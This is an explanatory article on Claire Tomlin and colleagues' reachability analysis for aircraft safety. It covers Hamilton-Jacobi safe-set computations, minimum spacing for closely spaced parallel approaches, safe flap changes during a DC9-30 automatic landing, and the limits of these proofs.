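# Claire Tomlin's work on proving aircraft automation safe: parallel approaches, automatic landing and cockpit displays

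## The method: computing which aircraft states can be kept safe

Reachability analysis is a technique from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. It identifies every condition from which a machine can end up in danger whatever its controller does. Between 2000 and 2008, the engineer Claire Tomlin and her colleagues used it to study how an aircraft can escape a neighbour that strays from a parallel approach, when a landing jet can safely change its flaps, and whether a cockpit display gives a pilot enough information to land or abort.

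The work grew out of Tomlin's 1998 doctoral thesis at Berkeley on air traffic management, written when NASA was putting more money into modernising air traffic control. "It's a wonderful control problem," Tomlin told Levy (2006), in *'Out of the blue,' a MacArthur award for aeronautics scholar Claire Tomlin*, citing bottlenecks, weather and equipment trouble. She taught at Stanford from 1998 to 2007 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 2005. Ian Mitchell, who took his doctorate at Stanford and moved to the University of British Columbia, developed the numerical methods and released the software. Alexandre Bayen led the study of automatic landing. Rodney Teo worked with Tomlin on parallel approaches. Meeko Oishi worked on cockpit displays with Tomlin and Asaf Degani, a NASA Ames specialist in how pilots misread automation. IEEE (2017), the electrical engineers' professional body, cited "avionics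 safety verification" as one of two grounds for giving Tomlin its transportation award.

### Why simulation is not enough

Engineers usually check a flight control system by simulating it many times. Each simulation follows one trajectory, and a system with many possible states and inputs has too many trajectories to simulate them all, as Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin point out in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005). In *Aircraft Autolander Safety Analysis Through Optimal Control-Based Reach Set Computation* (2007), Bayen, Mitchell and colleagues likewise object that Monte Carlo testing, which samples a large number of cases, gives no guarantee about any case outside the sample. A finer sample narrows the gaps between tested cases but does not eliminate them.

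Gaps between the simulated conditions matter more when an aircraft is automated. Plain aircraft in smooth flight usually fly nearly the same path if they start from nearly the same condition, so the gaps hardly matter. But an autopilot can change its behaviour at a threshold, and two almost identical conditions can lie on either side of it. Simulation can then miss a dangerous case, which is discovered and fixed only after the aircraft is in service.

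In *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management* (1998), Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry noted that nobody had formally verified the advice that TCAS, the on-board collision-avoidance system, gives to pilots on a collision course. Two years later, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry wrote that the acceptance of new automation in air traffic control "depends on a provably-safe design". Richard Murray, an engineer at Caltech, described Tomlin's methods in Innovators Under 35's *Claire Tomlin* (2003) as critical to people who want to check that systems "do what they are supposed to do."

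### The vocabulary, and an example by hand

The *state* of an aircraft is the list of numbers that describe it at one instant, such as speed, flight-path angle (the angle of climb or descent) and altitude. A *mode* is a discrete setting of the aircraft or its autopilot, such as a flap position, and each mode has its own equations of motion. An aircraft with several modes is a *hybrid system* because its state changes smoothly within each mode and the aircraft can switch between modes.

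The *flight envelope* is the range of states that regulations and aerodynamics allow in a given mode. An aircraft inside the envelope can still be unsafe, because it may already be heading out with no way to avoid leaving. The *backward reachable set* contains all states from which the system can reach a given target set, here the unsafe states. Removing this set from the envelope leaves the *safe set*, the largest part of the envelope in which some choice of controls can keep the aircraft.

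A toy case (an illustration, not taken from Tomlin's papers) shows the difference. An aircraft at height *z* is sinking at speed *w*. It can slow its descent at a rate of at most *a*, and its landing gear tolerates a touchdown at *w*₀ or less. Slowing from *w* to *w*₀ at the full rate uses up a height of (*w*² − *w*₀²)/(2*a*), so a soft landing is possible only from

z ≥ (w² − w₀²)/(2a).

With *w* = 5 m/s, *w*₀ = 1.8 m/s and *a* = 2 m/s², the aircraft needs about 5.4 m of height to slow its descent enough. An aircraft sinking at 5 m/s at a height of 4 m has not yet violated a safety limit, but it will land too hard whatever the pilot does, so it lies in the backward reachable set. The same formula determines whether a safe landing is still possible for every combination of height and sink rate, including those a simulation would skip.

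### The general computation

Real equations of motion rarely allow such a shortcut, so the method solves a partial differential equation instead of using algebra. It starts from a function *l* of the state that is zero or negative on the unsafe states and positive everywhere else. It sets a second function, *J*, equal to *l* at time zero and solves the equation for *J* backward in time. Ten seconds before time zero, the states where *J* is zero or negative are those from which the aircraft can be forced into the unsafe set within ten seconds.

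The rule for running *J* backward is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Write *x* for the state, *u* for the control, *d* for the disturbance (wind, say, or the other pilot) and *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) for the rate at which the state changes. In the form that Mitchell and colleagues use, with the players' letters changed, the equation is

−∂J/∂t = min{0, H(x, ∂J/∂x)},

where H(x, p) = max over u of [min over d of p · f(x, u, d)].

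The product *p* · *f*, where *p* is the gradient of *J*, is the rate at which *J* changes along the aircraft's path. Higher *J* means further from danger, so the controller picks the *u* that makes this rate as large as possible, and the disturbance then makes it as small as possible. If the resulting rate *H* is negative, the aircraft is moving toward danger even with the best control. *J* at that state therefore drops as the computation steps further back in time, and states where *J* reaches zero join the unsafe set. Often the set stops growing after a while, and the controller can then keep the aircraft safe for all time from any state still outside it.

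The toy example follows this rule. The aircraft's height above the critical curve is *h* = *z* − (*w*² − *w*₀²)/(2*a*). It changes at the rate −*w* + *wu*/*a*, where *u* is the braking that the pilot applies. The rate is zero under full braking (*u* = *a*) and negative under anything less. *H* is therefore zero on the curve, so the curve does not move.

The order of the max and the min matters. Tomlin and colleagues let the controller choose first and the disturbance respond to that choice, which can only make the unsafe set larger. Mitchell and colleagues specify that the disturbance may depend on the control up to the present instant, but not on its future values. If a gust in the toy example could take away 0.5 m/s² of the braking, the required height would rise from 5.4 m to about 7.3 m. This caution makes the calculation somewhat pessimistic. It treats an unknown but constant quantity,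 such as the aircraft's weight, as if it could change from one instant to the next in the most harmful way.

The "min with zero" prevents an aircraft that passes through the unsafe set and comes out the other side from counting as safe. Without it, *J* would record only where the aircraft is at the end of the period. Suppose the toy aircraft is 1 m up and sinking at 5 m/s. It hits the runway at about 4.6 m/s, but the equations don't include the runway, so if they run on, the aircraft keeps braking underground until its sink rate is an acceptable 1.8 m/s. With the cap at zero, *J* can fall or stay the same as the computation goes backward but can never rise, so a state that has become unsafe stays unsafe.

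This term took several attempts to get right. The 2000 version applied the cap only where *J* was already at or below zero, which could produce jumps in *J* that computers handle badly. A later version took the minimum in a separate step, but it was unsound for some unsafe sets with awkward shapes. Mitchell and colleagues applied the cap everywhere and proved that the region where *J* is at or below zero is then exactly the backward reachable set. Their proof lets the disturbance freeze the motion at any moment. If the aircraft enters the unsafe set, the disturbance can hold it there until the end of the period, so it is enough to check the final state.

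*J* can also develop kinks, where it has no gradient and the equation has no ordinary meaning. Mathematicians found the right generalised solution for such cases, the "viscosity solution", in the early 1980s. Level set methods, which Stanley Osher and James Sethian devised for tracking moving surfaces, approximate this solution on a grid of points.

### From the safe set to a control rule

The same computation also shows how to control the aircraft. Strictly inside the safe set, any control is safe for the moment. On the boundary, the controller must choose one that keeps *J* from falling, which in the toy example means full braking. In *Controller Design for Safety Critical Systems*, slides by Tomlin, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) state the rule for a coloured diagram: "On boundary, apply control to stay out of red". Tomlin's papers call such a controller "least restrictive". Bayen and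 colleagues see it as a filter on top of an ordinary autopilot, which can fly for comfort or performance until the aircraft nears the boundary.

Tomlin and colleagues worked this out in 2000 for a DC-8 at cruising speed. The envelope was a rectangle, with speeds from 180 to 240 m/s and flight-path angles from 22.5 degrees down to 22.5 degrees up. Thrust could vary between 40 and 80 kilonewtons. Two corners of the rectangle turned out to be unsafe. In one the aircraft is slow and climbing steeply, and even full thrust cannot stop its speed from dropping below the minimum. At exactly 180 m/s, the steepest climb angle γ that it can sustain satisfies

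sin γ = (maximum thrust − drag)/weight.

From that point the boundary of the safe set curves up to the top edge of the rectangle. Anywhere on the curve, the only permissible control is full thrust with the nose as low as allowed. In the opposite corner, where the aircraft is fast and diving, it must use minimum thrust with the nose as high as allowed. Along the straight part of the low-speed edge, the pitch is free, but thrust must at least equal the drag plus the part of the weight that acts along the flight path.

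### Adding the mode switches

An aircraft that cannot be kept safe in its current mode may still be kept safe if it can change mode in time. A switch outside the controller's command may also put a safe aircraft in danger. The computation therefore has to find the states from which the disturbance can drive the aircraft into the unsafe set before the controller can bring it to a safe switch.

Tomlin and colleagues find the safe states by repeatedly shrinking a candidate set, which starts as the whole envelope in every mode. In each mode, they mark a state as bad if it lies outside the candidate set or if an uncontrolled switch from it could lead outside. They mark a state as an exit if the controller can force a switch from it to a state inside the set. They then use two linked Hamilton-Jacobi equations to find the states from which the disturbance can push the aircraft into a bad state before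 it reaches an exit, and they remove those states. A switch that previously counted as safe may lead to one of the removed states, so they repeat the procedure on the smaller set. If a round removes nothing, the remaining states form the largest safe set, but there is no general guarantee that this will happen.

In one example, the computation took three rounds. Two aircraft at the same altitude, on headings 120 degrees apart, must stay at least five nautical miles from each other. To avoid a conflict, both turn right by 90 degrees, fly a half circle and return to their original headings. Their speeds were fixed, so only the start and width of the turn had to be chosen. The result was a map of relative positions showing where the turn must not begin yet, because it would cause a loss of separation, where it may begin, and the boundary where it must. From some positions no turn helped, but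 a wider circle reduced their number.

Once the DC-8's five autopilot modes were included, the pruning removed nothing and wrongly left the entire rectangle marked as safe, including the bad corners. The model allowed the autopilot to switch modes infinitely often in zero time, so time stopped advancing and the simulated aircraft never left the envelope. Tomlin and colleagues fixed this by requiring a minimum stay in each mode. A proof of safety covers only the aircraft described by the equations, and a flaw in those equations can make unsafe states appear safe.

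### Accuracy and cost

The theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a computer only approximates that solution. To measure the error, Mitchell and colleagues took a pursuit game between two identical vehicles, for which theory gives the exact answer, and compared about 240,000 points on the boundary. The largest error was about the width of one grid cell, and the average was under 3 per cent of a cell. They also ran the method on roughly 1,600 cases from the air traffic centre at Oakland, California, where it detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. However, the error can go either way. A state just outside the computed unsafe set may actually be inside the true one, so a strict guarantee requires an added margin. Rival methods from a field called viability theory could already guarantee the direction of the error, but they located the boundary less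 precisely.

The amount of computation is the more serious limit. The grid must cover every combination of the state variables, so with 100 points along each axis, a model with three variables needs a million points, one with four needs a hundred million and one with five needs ten billion. In the two-aircraft example of 2000, which used about 90,000 points, each round of pruning took about 75 minutes on a 300 MHz workstation. By 2003, when Tomlin, Mitchell, Bayen and Oishi surveyed the method, a three-dimensional computation took about five minutes, a four-dimensional one took days and a five-dimensional one took weeks.

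A full description of an airliner has far more than five variables, so choosing what to leave out is a large part of the work. Some variables can be removed without making the model less accurate. Describing two aircraft at the same altitude takes six numbers, two for each position and one for each heading, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and relative heading, which take three. Other simplifications make the model less realistic. The landing model of Bayen and colleagues uses only speed, flight-path angle and altitude by assuming that the pilot can change the wing's angle to the oncoming air instantly.

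## How far apart two aircraft must be on parallel approaches

San Francisco's two east-west runways lie 750 ft apart, centreline to centreline. In clear weather the airport used to land aircraft on them side by side, at up to 54 arrivals an hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned side-by-side approaches there in March 2026. The ban and a runway repaving project together cut the maximum to 36 an hour, and the FAA does not plan to lift the ban when the repaving ends (Insurance Journal, 2026). In August the FAA introduced a clear-weather procedure that keeps one aircraft of each pair ahead of the other. Airport officials thought it could raise arrivals to 42 an hour (ABC7 San Francisco, *FAA launches new SFO landing procedure to speed up arrivals, reduce delays*, 2026).

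Under the old procedure, pilots had to confirm that they could see the aircraft beside them, and the FAA already prohibited simultaneous approaches in poor visibility, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Limits Parallel Approaches in San Francisco* (2026). An airport that depends on simultaneous approaches therefore loses capacity whenever cloud or fog comes in.

Pairing aircraft this closely creates two hazards. An aircraft's wings leave a wake of rotating air that can upset another aircraft flying through it. Either aircraft may also blunder, meaning it strays from its approach path and cuts across the other's.

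### The FAA's spacing rules

The required spacing depends on the distance between the runways. If they are at least 3,600 ft apart, *Chapter 5. Radar* in the FAA's controller handbook allows independent approaches. Once aircraft are established on their paths, there is no minimum spacing between those on one path and those on the other. Controllers watch a strip between the paths, the "no transgression zone", and order an aircraft to turn away if its neighbour enters the strip. With radar that updates at least every 1.2 seconds, the runways can be as close as 3,100 ft, or 2,500 ft if one approach is offset by 2.5 to 3 degrees.

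Controllers can also stagger the arrivals. For runways 2,500 to 3,600 ft apart, successive aircraft on the two paths must be at least one nautical mile (6,076 ft) from each other, measured diagonally. The minimum is 1.5 miles for runways up to 8,300 ft apart and 2 miles for runways up to 9,000 ft apart.

Parallel approaches to runways less than 2,500 ft apart need special authorisation. The FAA's *Simultaneous Dependent Approaches to Closely Spaced Parallel Runways* (2023) lists the permitted airports, including San Francisco, where the diagonal minimum is again one nautical mile. Most of its conditions concern wakes. The leader cannot be a heavy jet or a Boeing 757, and the follower takes the higher of two descent paths because wakes sink. At San Francisco's east-west pair, the follower's path is 111 ft higher at seven nautical miles from the leader's runway. Another procedure in the FAA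 handbook covers runways 750 to 3,000 ft apart. The follower approaches at an angle, and its pilot must keep the leader in sight on the last stretch.

At 150 knots, an aircraft takes 24 seconds to fly one nautical mile. Two aircraft might be able to fly closer together if each were guaranteed to escape the other's blunder. Teo and Tomlin (2000) calculated the minimum safe spacing in *Computing Provably Safe Aircraft to Aircraft Spacing for Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*.

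### The blunder as a pursuit game

Teo and Tomlin assume that both aircraft know their positions from satellite navigation and broadcast them to each other. They treat the straying aircraft, the *blunderer*, as a pursuer trying to get within 500 ft of its neighbour, the *evader*. A real blunder is not deliberate, but if the evader can escape a pilot who is trying to catch it, it can also escape one who makes a mistake within the same limits of speed and turn rate.

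The evader's escape manoeuvre is fixed in advance. In the first worked example, the evader flies at 150 knots and makes a climbing turn away from the blunderer. Its heading stays the same for the first 2.6 seconds, to allow time to roll into the turn. It then turns at 4.2 degrees per second until it has turned 45 degrees, about 13.3 seconds after the manoeuvre began.

Three numbers describe the situation as seen from the blunderer: the evader's distance to the right (*x*), its distance ahead (*y*) and its heading relative to the blunderer's (*ψ*). Let *v* and *ω* be the evader's speed and turn rate, and *V* and *Ω* the blunderer's. With these letters, the equations of motion are

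dx/dt = v sin ψ − Ωy

dy/dt = v cos ψ − V + Ωx

dψ/dt = ω − Ω.

The first two equations contain terms with *Ω* because the axes turn with the blunderer. When the blunderer turns right, everything around it seems to swing left.

Loss of separation occurs when *x*² + *y*² = 500². The computation starts from this circle and keeps only the points where the blunderer can reduce the distance further. From each point, it traces the blunderer's fastest route backward in time. The starting points of these routes form the boundary of the *danger zone*, the positions from which the chosen escape is not guaranteed to work. The zone is a backward reachable set, computed from the 500 ft circle instead of the edge of the flight envelope.

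Simple geometry shows why two aircraft abreast on runways 750 ft apart are inside the zone. They have only 250 ft to spare. At 150 knots and 4.2 degrees per second, the blunderer flies a circle of radius *R* ≈ 3,450 ft, and after *t* seconds it has moved sideways by

R(1 − cos Ωt).

This reaches 250 ft in about 5 seconds. The evader spends 2.6 seconds rolling into its turn, so even if it reacts the instant the blunder begins, the distance falls to 500 ft after about 6.6 seconds. If the blunderer keeps turning, the two are about 340 ft apart when the escape manoeuvre ends. Placing one aircraft well ahead of the other gives the evader more time and leaves room for the blunderer to cross in front of or behind it.

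### The blunderer's fastest route

At the moment of contact, the blunderer's most dangerous choice is to turn toward the evader as hard as it can, flying at top speed if the evader is ahead or at minimum speed if the evader is behind. Earlier in the route, the most dangerous choice may be different.

The direction from the blunderer to the evader at contact determines when the choice changes. As long as the blunderer's nose points within 90 degrees of that direction, speed brings it closer. If it points further away, speed carries it in the wrong direction, so it should fly slowly until it has turned far enough. Let *s* be the angle between the blunderer's nose and the evader at contact. If *s* is less than 90 degrees, the change from slow to fast comes

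(90° − s)/Ω

seconds before contact, where *Ω* is now the maximum turn rate. With *s* = 60 degrees and *Ω* = 4.2 degrees per second, that is about 7 seconds.

The other surprise is that the blunderer's fastest route to contact can begin with a turn away from the evader, if the evader will end up behind it. The blunderer then turns toward the evader 2(180° − *s*)/*Ω* seconds before contact. Turning one way and then the other slows the blunderer's forward progress, which lets an evader behind it catch up. A blunderer that seems to be returning to its own path may therefore still be dangerous.

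Teo and Tomlin solved the equations of motion exactly, so these switching times and the aircraft's positions along each route can be calculated from formulas. A computer can therefore draw the zone without a grid or step-by-step integration. Their MATLAB program drew it about twice a second, fast enough to redraw the zone during an approach.

### Merz's game of two identical cars

The simplified equations come from a 1972 paper by A. W. Merz on two identical cars. In Merz's game, both vehicles travel at the same constant speed and each can choose its turn rate at every moment. The pursuer wins if it gets within a set distance of the other vehicle, called the capture radius. *Games of Two Identical Vehicles* (Mitchell, 2001) explains that only the ratio of the capture radius to the turning radius matters, so the same solution fits cars and aircraft.

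Mitchell reconstructed the boundary between capture and escape. For any fixed relative heading, it consists of half the capture circle and two smooth curves that meet at a sharp point. Each point on the curves starts a route of a few stretches, in which each vehicle either turns as hard as it can or flies straight. Mitchell and colleagues used this boundary in their accuracy test, and Mitchell published the calculation as Matlab code so others could run the same check.

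Teo and Tomlin changed the game so that the blunderer can vary its speed and the evader cannot react once it has started its escape. An evader that could respond to each of the blunderer's moves would do at least as well over the same period, so fixing the escape can enlarge the danger zone but never shrink it. Fixing the escape also simplifies the calculation, which then has to search over only the blunderer's choices.

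### From the danger zone to a minimum spacing

The danger zone's shape depends on the two aircraft's relative heading, and neither aircraft's position is known exactly. Teo and Tomlin therefore surround the evader with a circle of possible positions and draw the danger zone for the whole range of possible headings. If each aircraft has a sensor error of 15 ft and may drift another 15 ft between updates, the circle has a radius of 60 ft. The evader must start its escape if any of the zones touches the circle.

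The minimum lengthwise spacing is the distance that keeps the zones clear of this circle during a normal approach. To find out how much aircraft normally deviate, Teo and Tomlin used 27 approaches flown by a Beechcraft Queen Air, a light twin-engined aircraft. With a conventional course-deviation display, 95 per cent of the deviations were within 129 ft sideways and 8.4 degrees in heading. A "tunnel in the sky" display, which draws the approach path over a synthetic view ahead, reduced these figures to 32 ft and 4.2 degrees.

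Two light aircraft flying at 100 knots to runways 750 ft apart needed a spacing of about 1,500 ft with the conventional display, or roughly nine seconds of flight. This allows 2 seconds for the evader's pilot to respond and 2.5 seconds for the aircraft to roll. The tunnel display reduced the spacing only slightly on these runways but considerably on runways 1,700 ft apart, where accurate flying is more likely to keep an aircraft entirely to the side of the danger zone.

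Letting the evader turn either way shortened the required spacing only slightly at 750 ft and made no difference at 1,700 ft. From some positions behind the blunderer, a turn toward the blunderer's approach path works when a turn away does not, but it may take the evader through the blunderer's wake.

The required spacing depended much more on the blunderer's assumed turn rate than on its speed. Allowing the speed to vary by 10 knots either way, instead of not at all, changed the spacing by less than 150 ft, while changing the turn-rate limit changed it by hundreds of feet. The spacing also increased when the evader rolled slowly, because rolling slowly has the same effect as reacting late.

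### Simulations and flight tests

Teo and Tomlin then tested the alerting program on a more detailed model of a Boeing 747, again with runways 750 ft apart. For two such aircraft at 150 knots, the calculated minimum was 1,191 ft, and each simulation started at that spacing. The blunderer followed eight scripts, ranging from a normal approach to a sudden 30-degree turn across the evader's path. They ran each script once with the evader ahead and once with it behind, for a total of 16 simulations. The aircraft never came within 500 ft of each other, and the evader never needed to escape when it was ahead.

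Two 747s can fly closer together than two light aircraft largely because the assumed blunder is gentler. In a level turn, the bank angle *φ* satisfies tan *φ* = *VΩ*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The light aircraft's limit of 10.9 degrees per second corresponds to a bank of about 45 degrees, and the 747's limit of 2.7 degrees per second to about 20. Teo and Tomlin also list no pilot delay for the 747. The figure of 1,191 ft therefore applies to a fairly gentle blunder and a prompt escape.

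The simulations are a useful check that the simple equations work for an aircraft that rolls and turns more realistically. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because the blundering aircraft followed a script instead of choosing the most harmful route.

Flight tests followed on DragonFly, Stanford's pair of unmanned aircraft with 10-foot wingspans. Teo, Jang and Tomlin began flying the two together on approach patterns in June 2003 (*Automated multiple UAV flight*, 2004). One aircraft blundered into the other's path, and the other escaped automatically, based on their relative positions. In June 2004 the team flew its software on two full-size jets, an F-15 fighter and a T-33 trainer, that Boeing used as a test platform. These flights showed that the calculation could run in the air on real position data, but a handful of staged blunders cannot establish how safe the spacing would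 be in airline service.

### What the guarantee covers

Several of the simplifications make the result more cautious. The model uses only horizontal distance, but the evader also climbs as it turns, so the true distance between the aircraft is never less than the calculated one. The model also lets the blunderer change its speed and turn rate instantly, which no real aircraft can do.

The proof applies only if the blunderer stays within the assumed limits on speed and turn rate, and those limits are not conservative. In the 747 simulations, the evader banks to 30 degrees. A blunderer that held the same bank at 150 knots would turn at about 4.2 degrees per second, well above the limit of 2.7. Higher limits would cover such a blunder, but they would increase the spacing and so reduce the benefit of pairing the aircraft.

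The guarantee also ends with the manoeuvre. Teo and Tomlin assume, without proving it, that an evader that completes its turn safely stays safe afterward. This is reasonable if the blundering pilot is merely confused. Some cut-off is unavoidable, because a faster blunderer could keep chasing an evader that flew straight on and eventually catch it. Extending the turn beyond 45 degrees prolongs the protection but requires more spacing.

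The proof also excludes wakes. The alerting program has a separate rule for them, which orders an escape if an evader flying behind the blunderer comes within 200 ft of it laterally. The FAA's one-mile minimum is about four times the light-aircraft result and five times the 747 result, but it is based on an assessment of wake encounters and on ground radar. Teo and Tomlin's figures therefore do not show that the FAA could safely shorten it.

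In 1997, Carpenter and Kuchar published a probability-based alerting method for parallel approaches, which Teo and Tomlin count among earlier work that relied on empirical data and Monte Carlo simulation. Such a method can give less weight to unlikely blunders, but its estimates depend on assumptions about how pilots go wrong, and there are few real blunders on which to base those assumptions. Calculating the danger zone requires only limits on what the blundering aircraft can do.

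The drawback is that some escapes are unnecessary. In one of the 747 scripts, the blunderer drifted away from the evader and then overcorrected on the way back to its own path. It never crossed the evader's path, but its heading pointed far enough toward the evader to trigger an escape. In service, the evader would have to abandon its landing and fly around the airport again, which uses up some of the capacity that paired approaches are meant to add.

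## Changing flaps safely during an automatic landing

A landing aircraft has to stay inside its flight envelope, which changes during the descent because the pilot extends the flaps in steps. In the landing that Bayen and colleagues describe, the approach begins about 10 nautical miles from touchdown, with the landing gear down and the flaps at their first setting. About 5 miles out, the autopilot picks up the glide slope, a beam that leads down to the runway, typically at 3 degrees. The pilot extends the flaps further so that the aircraft can descend without gaining speed, and reaches the full setting by 1,000 ft. At about 50 ft, the aircraft leaves the beam and flares, raising its nose to soften the touchdown.

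Flaps are panels at the back of the wing, and slats are panels at the front. Extending the flaps increases lift at any given angle of attack, the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but lowers the angle at which the wing stalls and the aircraft may become uncontrollable. Slats raise that angle again, and on this aircraft they move automatically with the flaps. In 2007, pilots still moved the flap lever by hand, even when an autopilot flew the rest of the landing. To automate the lever, a designer would need to know when each flap change is safe.

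Bayen and colleagues therefore asked whether an aircraft with a given speed, flight-path angle, altitude and flap setting could land safely using some sequence of flap changes while its thrust stayed fixed. They answered this for a simplified model of the DC9-30, a twin-engined airliner. Mitchell's doctoral thesis (2002), *Application of Level Set Methods to Control and Reachability Problems*, ends with an earlier version of the example.

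### The model

The state consists of the speed *V*, the flight-path angle *γ* and the altitude *z*. With thrust *T*, angle of attack *α*, mass *m*, lift *L* and drag *D*, the equations of motion are

dV/dt = (T cos α − D − mg sin γ)/m

dγ/dt = (T sin α + L − mg cos γ)/(mV)

dz/dt = V sin γ.

Lift and drag depend on the lift coefficient *c* = *c*₀ + 4.2*α*, with *α* in radians. The flap setting enters only through *c*₀. In newtons,

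L = 68.6 c V² and D = (2.7 + 3.08 c²) V².

The aircraft's mass is 60,000 kg. Thrust stays at idle, 20 per cent of the 160,000 N maximum, so the pilot steers with the angle of attack alone.

The stall speed is the speed at which the greatest possible lift just equals the weight. With clean wings (no flaps or slats), the wing stalls at 16 degrees, or 0.279 radians. The greatest lift coefficient is then 0.2 + 4.2 × 0.279 = 1.37, and

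V = √(mg/(68.6 × 1.37)) ≈ 79.0 m/s.

With full flaps, the stall angle is 18 degrees, the maximum lift coefficient is 2.57, and the stall speed falls to 57.75 m/s. The model has three fixed flap positions and two transitions between them. For each transition, Bayen and colleagues average the lift of the two neighbouring positions and use the lower of their stall angles.

| Flap mode | *c*₀ | Stall angle | Stall speed (m/s) | 1.3 × stall speed (m/s) |
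|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wing | 0.2 | 16° | 79.01 | 102.7 |
| Clean to 25° | 0.5 | 16° | 71.58 | 93.1 |
| 25° | 0.8 | 20° | 61.50 | 80.0 |
| 25° to 50° | 1.025 | 18° | 60.46 | 78.6 |
| 50° (full) | 1.25 | 18° | 57.75 | 75.1 |

In every mode the speed must not exceed 83 m/s, and the flight path must lie between level and 3 degrees down. At touchdown the sink rate must also stay within a limit, to protect the landing gear.

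The last column of the table matters because the paper gives two different minimum speeds. Its text sets the minimum at 1.3 times the stall speed, an FAA safety recommendation, but its list of limits contains only the stall speed itself. The computation almost certainly used the stall speed, because the published results include a safe region within the clean-wing envelope. With the factor of 1.3, a clean-wing aircraft would need to fly at 102.7 m/s or more, above the maximum of 83 m/s, so no clean-wing state would be allowed. The proof therefore permits flight down to the stall speed, without the usual margin. Restoring the margin would leave a usable speed range of only 3 m/s at 25 degrees of flap and 8 m/s at full flap.

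An aircraft that tracks a 3-degree glide slope perfectly is already at the envelope's flight path limit, so any dip below the beam counts as unsafe. The paper's text, however, allows a typical deviation of 0.7 degrees and mentions a suggestion to extend the range to 6 degrees.

### Working back from full flaps

The flaps in this model can only extend, so the modes form a chain with no loops. Bayen and colleagues start at the end of the chain, with full flaps, where no further switch is possible and the ordinary computation settles after about 15 seconds of simulated time. They then work back one mode at a time, using each mode's safe set to compute that of the mode before it, so they avoid the repeated pruning that the general method needs.

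Ten seconds after the pilot moves the lever, the aircraft enters the next mode, regardless of its state. To be safe, it must stay within the transition's own limits for those 10 seconds and then be inside the next mode's safe set. The computation treats everything outside either region as unsafe and runs the Hamilton-Jacobi equation back by exactly 10 seconds. Because of the cap at zero, it also counts an aircraft as unsafe if the aircraft leaves the next mode's safe set during the transition but returns in time, which is stricter than necessary.

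In the clean and 25-degree modes, the pilot chooses when to switch. A state in these modes is safe if the aircraft can land without switching, switch safely at once, or fly on to a state where switching is safe. The computation first marks the states that allow a safe switch and then prevents *J* from reaching zero there, so those states can never join the unsafe set. For this aircraft, every safe state in both modes allowed an immediate switch, so a pilot in a safe state would never have to wait to extend the flaps.

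The timed transitions were added partly for a mathematical reason. In lecture slides on the example, Mitchell (2004) explains that they rule out the infinitely fast switching that had spoiled the DC-8 computation. The slides also describe a fuller version in which the flaps can retract and take 30 seconds to go from clean to full, compared with 20 seconds in the 2007 model. With slower flaps, the aircraft would spend longer with only part of the extra lift.

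### Why six control inputs are enough

The computer has to find the control that makes *H* as large as possible at each grid point and time step, which could mean millions of searches. Bayen and colleagues proved that when thrust and angle of attack are both free, each search needs to check only six combinations of the two instead of a whole rectangle of them.

For a fixed angle of attack, *H* changes in a straight line with thrust, so the best thrust is either zero or the maximum. That leaves two edges of the rectangle, one for each thrust. Their ends are the four corners. Each edge can also have one peak somewhere in the middle, which makes six candidates. On the zero-thrust edge, *H* is quadratic in *α*, and a peak occurs where

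c = 11.1 p₂/(p₁V),

provided that *p*₁ is positive. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the slopes of *J* with respect to speed and flight-path angle. The formula balances the benefit of more lift, which lifts the flight path, against the drag that comes with it. The peak on the full-thrust edge has no such formula, so the computer finds it numerically. During the descent itself, with thrust fixed at idle, the search covers only the angle of attack.

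### Which states are safe

If the pilot cannot change the flaps, the clean-wing safe set reaches only a few metres above the runway. Allowing the pilot to extend the flaps expands this set to the top of the region that Bayen and colleagues computed. The safe set for the 25-degree setting grows much less, partly because the aircraft can leave the envelope during the 10 seconds it needs to reach full flaps.

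Some parts of the envelope are unsafe in every mode. An aircraft too close to the minimum speed slows below it, and one too close to the steepest permitted path soon descends too steeply. An aircraft that is low and descending steeply hits the runway too hard, and changing the flaps cannot help, because it takes 10 seconds and touchdown is two or three seconds away.

The braking formula from the toy example gives a feel for the sizes involved. Take an aircraft with full flaps on a 3-degree path, and a touchdown limit of 0.91 m/s, the figure in later papers that use this aircraft's data. At 70 m/s its lift can reach (70/57.75)² = 1.47 times its weight, so it can slow its descent at about 4.6 m/s² and needs roughly 1.4 m of height to flare. At 60 m/s the ratio is only 1.08 and the required height is nearly 6 m. (Both figures ignore the speed lost in the flare and the small upward pull of the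 engines.)

The clean-wing result is hard to reproduce from the published numbers. At 82 m/s and idle thrust, the equations allow a steady glide within every clean-wing limit, at an angle of attack of about 14.4 degrees and a descent angle of 1.9 degrees. An aircraft could hold this glide from any height and would have enough spare lift to flare in the last 4 m or so, so the safe set should extend upward even without a flap change. A higher thrust would explain the discrepancy. Bayen and colleagues used 70 per cent of maximum thrust in a later computation, and at that setting a clean aircraft in level flight would accelerate from 79 to 83 m/s in about four seconds and break the speed limit. But they specify idle thrust for the earlier one. The need to extend the flaps may therefore depend on the thrust setting, which the results do not cover.

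### Adding the angle of attack as a fourth variable

The elevators take time to rotate the aircraft, but the three-variable model lets the pilot change the angle of attack instantly. Bayen and colleagues therefore made the angle of attack a fourth state variable and let the pilot control how fast it changes, up to 0.35 radians (20 degrees) per second. They ran this version only for full flaps.

Whether the aircraft can land safely now depends on its starting angle. At 1 degree, the wing produces too little lift, the path steepens, and the aircraft has no safe route to the ground. At 17 degrees, a slow aircraft stalls and a fast one begins to climb. Landing is possible from angles in between, but the range narrows near the ground, and at a height of 2 m both very small and very large angles are unsafe.

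All else equal, the slower control can only shrink the safe set, so the three-variable model overestimates the set in this respect. The published results don't show by how much, because the four-variable computation also used 70 per cent of maximum thrust instead of idle.

### Weight, wind and damage

The proof also assumes a single weight. Stall speed rises with the square root of mass, so a DC9-30 of 45,000 kg would stall at about 68 m/s with clean wings and 50 m/s with full flaps, instead of 79 and 58 m/s at the assumed weight. The safe set would also change, so a flight computer would need a set for each weight or one that covers them all. The model has no wind and treats the aircraft as a single point whose lift and drag follow the formulas exactly.

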